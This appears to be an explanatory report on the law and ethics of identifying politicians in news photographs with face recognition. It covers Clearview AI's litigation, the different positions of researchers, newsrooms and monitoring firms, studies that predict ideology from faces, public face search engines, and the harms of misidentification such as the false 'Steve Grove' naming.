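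In the United States, the ACLU sued Clearview under the Illinois act. Their 2022 settlement permanently barred the company from giving private customers access to its database except in compliance with the act, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. A separate class action covered people across the country. Its settlement, approved in March 2025, would have given them a payment equivalent to a 23% stake in the company, because Clearview could not afford a large immediate payment.

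The federal appeals court in Chicago overturned that approval on 13 July 2026 and sent the case back to the lower court. In *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Hamilton (2026) explained that nobody had represented the people whose only claims were nationwide. The settlement gave each of them one share, compared with five for residents of California, New York and Virginia and ten for residents of Illinois. Hamilton noted that different state laws might justify different payments. Only the Illinois claims rested on a law written specifically for biometric data, and the court agreed that the other states' claims were "novel and untested". The court saw nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or letting Clearview continue its business.

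European regulators have been harsher, but they have had trouble enforcing their decisions. Those in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024. They rejected the idea that the company could compute biometric data from a picture just because it was on a public website. Vlačihová writes in *60 miliard tváří* that the affair is a test of the EU's ability to enforce the GDPR, and that the test is not going well so far. The European Commission has since said that untargeted scraping to build a face recognition database has no possible legal basis under the GDPR.

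In the United Kingdom, the dispute is over whether data protection law applies to Clearview at all. The ICO, the data protection regulator, describes the case in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A lower tribunal then ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only law enforcement and government clients outside the UK. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

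Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. UK law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the UK, and Clearview argued that its technology does not do this. It also warned that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police did not exempt Clearview (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The judgment still appears to be pending.

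The result will matter to American universities and companies that track British politicians. Under the Upper Tribunal's ruling, UK data protection law can apply to a project even if it is run from outside the UK, and EU law has a similar rule.

### A university, a newsroom and a monitoring firm

Text labels involve no biometric data, so Illinois's act does not apply to them. The three users therefore face similar rules when they use text labels, but different rules when they use face recognition.

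| | University study | Newsroom | Commercial monitoring firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text labels in the EU | Public task or legitimate interest | Legitimate interest, often with a journalism exemption | Legitimate interest, but candidates can object |
| Face recognition under the GDPR | Research exception, where EU or national law provides for it | Journalism exemption, where national law provides one | No clear ground without consent |
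| AI Act high-risk rules from December 2027 | Exempt if the software exists only for research | Probably apply | Probably apply |
| Face recognition in Illinois | Public universities and some private ones are exempt | No exemption; a free-speech defence is uncertain | No exemption, and a ban on profiting from the data |
| Bystanders in the EU | Scanning them must be necessary for the research | Depends on the national exemption | No practical way to get their consent |

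The university has the strongest case for using face recognition, if it limits how many faces it scans. It could first search captions and URLs, then run face recognition only on pictures whose text names a candidate. This avoids scanning most bystanders but misses candidates the text doesn't name, such as Amy Klobuchar, whom Getty's caption left out. Checking a random sample of the remaining pictures by hand would give an estimate of how many candidates were missed, without scanning more faces.

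Other researchers need the gallery to repeat the study, but a file of candidates' embeddings is biometric data. Researchers can instead publish a list of the reference photographs and the name and version of the model, so that others can rebuild the gallery without receiving the embeddings.

For a newsroom, the purpose matters as much as the method. A reporter who uses a tool such as Who The Hill to identify a member of Congress for a story is clearly doing journalism. The reporter's employer has a weaker claim to be doing journalism if it scans the faces in its whole archive to sell more pictures to advertisers. Copying names from existing captions into the archive's "person shown" field would serve the same commercial purpose without creating biometric data, although an editor would have to check that each person is in the picture.

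An Illinois newspaper would have to rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Clearview tried this defence against the ACLU, and in 2021 a state judge accepted that making faceprints had some constitutional protection but let the case continue. A newspaper reporting on elections would have a better argument than a company selling searches for strangers' faces, but it would take a legal risk with every bystander it scanned.

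The monitoring firm is in the weakest legal position. Selling campaigns a weekly chart of how often each candidate appears in the news is neither journalism nor, in most cases, scientific research. The GDPR's exception for statistics is unlikely to help, because Recital 162 describes statistical results as aggregate data rather than personal data, and a count of one candidate's appearances is still data about that candidate. The firm's client might consent to face recognition, but the client's opponents would have little reason to. In Illinois, even a signed release would not lift the ban on profiting from biometric data. The firm's safest option is to use text labels and pay people to check a sample of the pictures.

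## Ethical arguments about recognising political figures

Illinois law lets a public university scan every face in a news photograph of a rally, while a private company would need a written release from each person. The people in the crowd have the same interests in both cases, so whether it is right to scan them is a separate question from whether it is lawful.

### Why recognising politicians can be justified

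Candidates want the public to recognise them, so they put their faces on posters. Naming a senator in a newspaper photograph reveals only what an attentive reader could have seen. Press coverage can affect an election, and counting the candidates in many photographs can show whether an outlet treats them fairly.

The argument for recognising politicians covers their public activities. The same software could also find a candidate in a stranger's holiday pictures or in a photograph taken outside a medical clinic, but an interest in campaign coverage does not justify searching those pictures. A project therefore needs to limit which pictures it searches as well as which people it searches for.

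Face recognition can also correct an unfairness in text labels. A study based on captions would miss Amy Klobuchar in the inauguration selfie but count the two male senators beside her. If editors leave women out of captions more often than men, the study's results will make those omissions look like a lack of photographs of women.

Hand-coding a random sample of photographs could reveal the same omission without scanning any faces. Face recognition is therefore easier to justify for minor candidates, who appear too rarely for a sample to be very useful.

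### The other people in the picture

One objection to face recognition is that, to find one candidate among 30 supporters, the software has to compare all 31 faces with its gallery. The usual reply is that the software can delete the unmatched embeddings immediately, so nobody can use them to look for the supporters later.

Researchers lose little by deleting the embeddings, because they can recompute them from the saved pictures. Anyone else who obtains the pictures can do the same, so deletion works best if researchers also restrict access to the collection. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld advise researchers not to release photographs that could identify people. For news pictures, publishing a list of web addresses lets other researchers check the work without creating another copy of the archive.

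Another objection is that someone could use a tool built to recognise politicians to identify protesters. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld warn that governments could match faces in protest photographs to identity records and punish the people they find. Limiting the gallery to office-holders restricts the original project, but someone else could use the same code to identify 50 activists just by supplying their portraits.

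Governments have already extended face recognition systems in this way. *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* (Cox, 2025) reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was identifying people in the field with a system that ordinarily photographs travellers entering or leaving the country.

Still, police forces can get face recognition software without a political scientist's help, so abandoning a study of senators would not deprive them of it. The project adds to the danger mainly if it creates something new. Unlike a gallery of 50 senators, a searchable database of every face in ten years of news photographs, with dates and places, would be valuable to a government looking for dissidents.

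Consent is a harder problem. Someone who attends a rally accepts being seen there, and perhaps being photographed, but the picture is difficult to find if the caption does not name them. Face search removes that protection, because an employer could use a staff portrait to find the rally picture years later. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld make a similar point about a social media user who posts a photograph of three friends at a baseball game. The user may have accepted that researchers will study public posts, but the friends have not clearly agreed to anything.

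A study that checks every face in a news photograph against 50 candidates uses the faces of any supporters in the picture without their permission, even if it then deletes the embeddings so that nobody can search for those supporters. People who judge the study by its consequences will probably accept this, but people who think everyone should control the use of their own face will object, even if the comparison takes a fraction of a second. Better security cannot settle that disagreement, but scanning fewer pictures reduces the number of people affected.

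Some studies do not need to name people. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld, for example, used software to estimate the age, sex and race of people in protest pictures without identifying anyone.

### Where "political figure" ends

The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, states in its code of ethics that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than public figures and others who seek power, influence or attention. This test is useful, but many people do not fit clearly into either group.

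**Local candidates** seek power, though often only a little. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, collected 5,230 photographs that candidates in Denmark's 2017 municipal elections had given to the public broadcaster DR. Danish political scientists call these candidates the "last amateurs in politics". Identifying them in campaign coverage seems fair, but the researchers used the photographs to train software that guesses ideology from faces, which few candidates could have expected when they sent in a portrait for voters. A candidate who lost in 2017 may have had no public role since, so a gallery should record the dates for which each person belongs in it.

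Whether a politician's staff count as public figures depends on their role. A press secretary speaks to the public on the politician's behalf. A junior aide who carries the bags is not a public figure just because they often appear beside the politician, even if they are in more pictures than the press secretary.

Adding a candidate's relatives to the gallery of reference photographs prevents software from mistaking them for the candidate, but it reduces their privacy. A spouse who gives campaign speeches has accepted some public attention. For other adult relatives, the software can use a reference photograph to reject a false match and then discard the result without recording a name. Researchers should leave children out of the gallery and have a person check doubtful pictures.

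Activists range from national leaders who give interviews to people who march once. A study of how the press portrays a movement's leaders could reasonably identify those leaders in photographs. Identifying the marchers would add little to the study, and the resulting list of names could put them in danger.

Researchers should write down their rule before they see the results. Otherwise it is tempting to add each interesting stranger who keeps appearing.

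### Unequal errors in a study of fairness

If software misses female candidates more often than male ones, researchers studying representation may blame editors for a bias that came from the software. Women who are thinking of running for office may then conclude that the press will ignore them. False matches with other women could hide the missed candidates by bringing the total count of female candidates back up.

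Such a study should therefore report precision and recall for each group it compares. It should take candidates' sex and ethnicity from what they have published about themselves, because guessing them with software would introduce more unequal errors. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld cite 2018 tests in which commercial software correctly guessed the gender of 99% of lighter-skinned men but only 65% of darker-skinned women.

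If there are too few minority candidates to measure the errors reliably, the researcher should have a person label all the pictures or drop the comparison. A warning in the appendix about possible bias will not stop people from quoting the headline figure.

### Guessing someone's politics from their face

Naming a known politician and guessing a stranger's politics are different tasks, but the same kind of embedding can serve both, as Kosinski demonstrated in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021).

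Kosinski used Facebook and dating website profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. An open-source face recognition network turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a statistical model learned which combinations were more common among conservatives. Kosinski then tested the model on people who were not in its training data.

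Given one liberal and one conservative, Kosinski's model picked out the conservative 72% of the time. Human judges in earlier research were right 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, the model was still right 69% of the time.

The 72% accuracy is for pairs of faces, one from each group. If the model's scores for each group follow similar bell curves, it would classify about 66% of individuals correctly in an evenly divided population. Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users, who had chosen answers such as "centrist" or did not know. A real crowd includes such people, so even 66% overstates how well the model would do there.

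The study also explained little about what the model had detected. Head position alone predicted political orientation with 58% accuracy, and facial expression alone with 57%. Combining these with glasses and facial hair raised accuracy only to 59%.

Kosinski presented the result as a warning about privacy. Critics compared it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. VentureBeat headed part of its report "Defending pseudoscience". Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue that accurate predictions do not prove a theory about why faces and character are related, and that acting on a wrong theory harms people. They point out that companies already sell such predictions, including a product marketed to defence contractors that supposedly detects both "terrorism" and "bingo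 playing".

In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski replied that the study concerned images, which also contain non-biological cues such as self-presentation and image quality. Such cues affected accuracy in Rasmussen and colleagues' Danish study. Their software was right about 65% of the men, partly because it was using shirt collars. After the researchers cropped the collars out, accuracy fell to 61%, the same as for women. Accuracy was 57% for male members of the Danish parliament.

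Kosinski's next study, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023), did try to isolate the face itself. The researchers photographed volunteers at a private American university in identical black T-shirts, with neutral expressions and no make-up, jewellery or facial hair. Among the 591 people analysed, the model's predictions correlated with political views at 0.22 after adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

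The researchers applied a version of the model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians and found a correlation of 0.13, roughly equivalent to choosing correctly in 57% of pairs. This is evidence of a weak pattern that carries over to different people and pictures, but it does not establish a cause.

The study's claim that humans do about as well as the algorithm is less well supported. A single person's rating barely correlated with the volunteers' views (0.02). The reported human correlation of 0.21 comes from averaging 11 ratings per face, which was possible for only 145 faces. With 13 ratings, available for 59 faces, the correlation was again 0.02.

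Predicting political views from faces is useless for a study of candidates, since their parties are on the ballot. Both correct and incorrect predictions harm the bystanders in the photographs. At 66% accuracy, software would misjudge about 340 of 1,000 people in a crowd and expose the views of the other 660. Kosinski argues that even modest accuracy can matter when someone applies such predictions to a large population. This is another reason to delete bystanders' face embeddings, which are the input for such a model.

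### Face search engines open to everyone

PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* is a commercial site that finds pictures of a face across the web and calls itself "available for everyone". It invites people to look for their own pictures and advertises 99.5% accuracy, without separating false matches from misses. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* more openly promotes searching for others. It promises to "find anyone online" and covers social media, news sites and mugshots.

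Both companies accept requests to remove pictures, but this puts the burden on people who may not know the sites exist. A study with a fixed gallery never makes those people searchable.

Journalists use these services too. Decoherence Media, a non-profit investigative outlet, identified people in 25,000 photographs from the US government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Its co-founder Tristan Lee told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that the team used Amazon's Rekognition to match faces and searched PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID for names. In Lee's experience, PimEyes rarely returned the wrong person, while FaceCheck.ID made that mistake much more often but seemed to cover more social media.

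Decoherence chose strict settings because it preferred a missing name to a wrong one, and Lee eventually looked through all 25,000 pictures by hand. The team removed women if there was any sign that Epstein had abused them, and did not try to identify young women with no other clear connection to him. It made an exception for three women with credible claims of abuse because they had played key roles in his operation. The team made that decision deliberately and explained it, though people can disagree with it.

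A general face search tool lets its users decide whom to identify. *Reverse Image Search for the Epstein Files*, by rhowardstone, describes a tool that uses ArcFace to search the released documents for a face. Its users can search for victims in the same way as politicians.

In the United States, the dispute over face search has centred on masked ICE officers. Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* describes how the activist Dominick Skinner and volunteers use AI to guess what an officer looks like under a mask, then search for the generated face on sites such as PimEyes. Skinner said that they had identified at least 20 officers, that about 60% of the results were wrong matches, and that volunteers checked names before publishing them.

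Officers who arrest people use the power of the state, so the public has good reason to hold them accountable. But searching with a face that AI has partly invented is unreliable. The AI fills in the covered part from patterns in other faces, so a strong match may reflect features the officer does not have.

The political reaction was inconsistent. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had previously questioned government use of face recognition. In September 2025, Blackburn (2025) wrote to PimEyes to condemn its role in naming officers. A spokesperson told Ng that Blackburn opposed the public using the technology to name officers but supported its use by police. An aide to Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat who wants officers to identify themselves, said Peters had serious concerns about both uses.

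### The wrong Steve Grove

On 7 January 2026, a masked ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. According to PolitiFact, people on X asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask from pictures of the scene, and it produced images of a fictional face. Posts soon gave the agent's name as Steve Grove.

At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. One, the owner of a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke up to find his Facebook page under attack. He pointed out that he did not work for ICE, was not in Minnesota and had 20 inches of hair (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, quoted a post that called for finding "his address and whole history". People accused the newspaper of a cover-up, even after news organisations had identified the agent as a different man.

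The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher that people had probably run the invented face through a face-search tool, which returned "Steve Grove". But Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent Who Shot* (2026) found no clear explanation of how the name became attached to the agent. The case is firm evidence that a wrong name can do harm, but weaker evidence about face search.

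### Wrong captions and wrong matches

The harm from a misidentification depends on who can be wrongly named and whether anyone publishes the name. A face recognition system that searches a gallery of candidates can misidentify a stranger only as one of them, whereas a public face search engine can misidentify someone as almost anyone with a photograph online.

| Mistake | Who it may harm | How people can correct it |
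|---|---|---|
| Wrong caption | Either of the two people confused | The agency or editor issues a correction, though old copies may remain |
| False match in a gallery of candidates | Mainly the candidate, who seems to have been somewhere or met someone | A person compares the face with the candidate's portrait |
| False match in a public search | Often a private person, who may face accusations and threats | Each person who repeated the name has to withdraw it |

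A caption error can do more harm than a face recognition error. When broadcasters and newspapers confused Black British MPs with one another, they insulted those MPs publicly, while a false match in an unpublished dataset may change a total by one without embarrassing anyone. But a bad caption usually affects one picture or event, whereas face recognition software can repeat its mistake whenever the person it misidentified appears again.

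Errors in text labels can also cause face recognition errors. Indicator reported in 2026 that a photograph of a *Wired* journalist had replaced the picture of Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, on Wikipedia for a few days, apparently by accident. Face recognition software that used reference photographs collected from Wikipedia during those days would have identified the journalist as Spiegel.

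### Guidance for researchers and newsrooms

In 2019 the International Biometrics + Identity Association, a trade group, issued ethical standards that oppose collecting biometric data without people's knowledge and consent. The standards address companies that provide face recognition, which leaves a gap for groups that only use it. Skinner told Ng that the standards did not apply to his group for this reason, and a university or newspaper that rents Rekognition could make the same excuse.

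Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld tell researchers to consider whether they need to identify individuals at all, and to seek approval from their institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people. Approval is a minimum, because US federal rules exempt much research on publicly available information from full review, and a board may never ask what happens to the faces in the background. Researchers should still explain this in the application, along with who is in the gallery, how long the project keeps the embeddings and who can see the pictures.

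The most useful rule for newsrooms comes from a former New York police commissioner, quoted by Tech Policy Press, who called a face recognition match "merely a lead". Police have not always followed it, and ACLU of Maine notes that the known victims of the resulting wrongful arrests are virtually all Black. Reporters should confirm a match with evidence that does not depend on the face, such as the photographer's notes, a record of who attended or confirmation from the person pictured. A second face search is not enough, because another program may return the same wrong match when two people look alike.

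Names found in text need checking too. When *The New York Times* searched the Epstein files for prominent people, its reporters read each mention in its original context, according to DW. Newsrooms can do the same for a photograph by looking at the full picture and its caption before publishing a name. If the evidence is still uncertain, they can describe what the person is doing and leave the name out.
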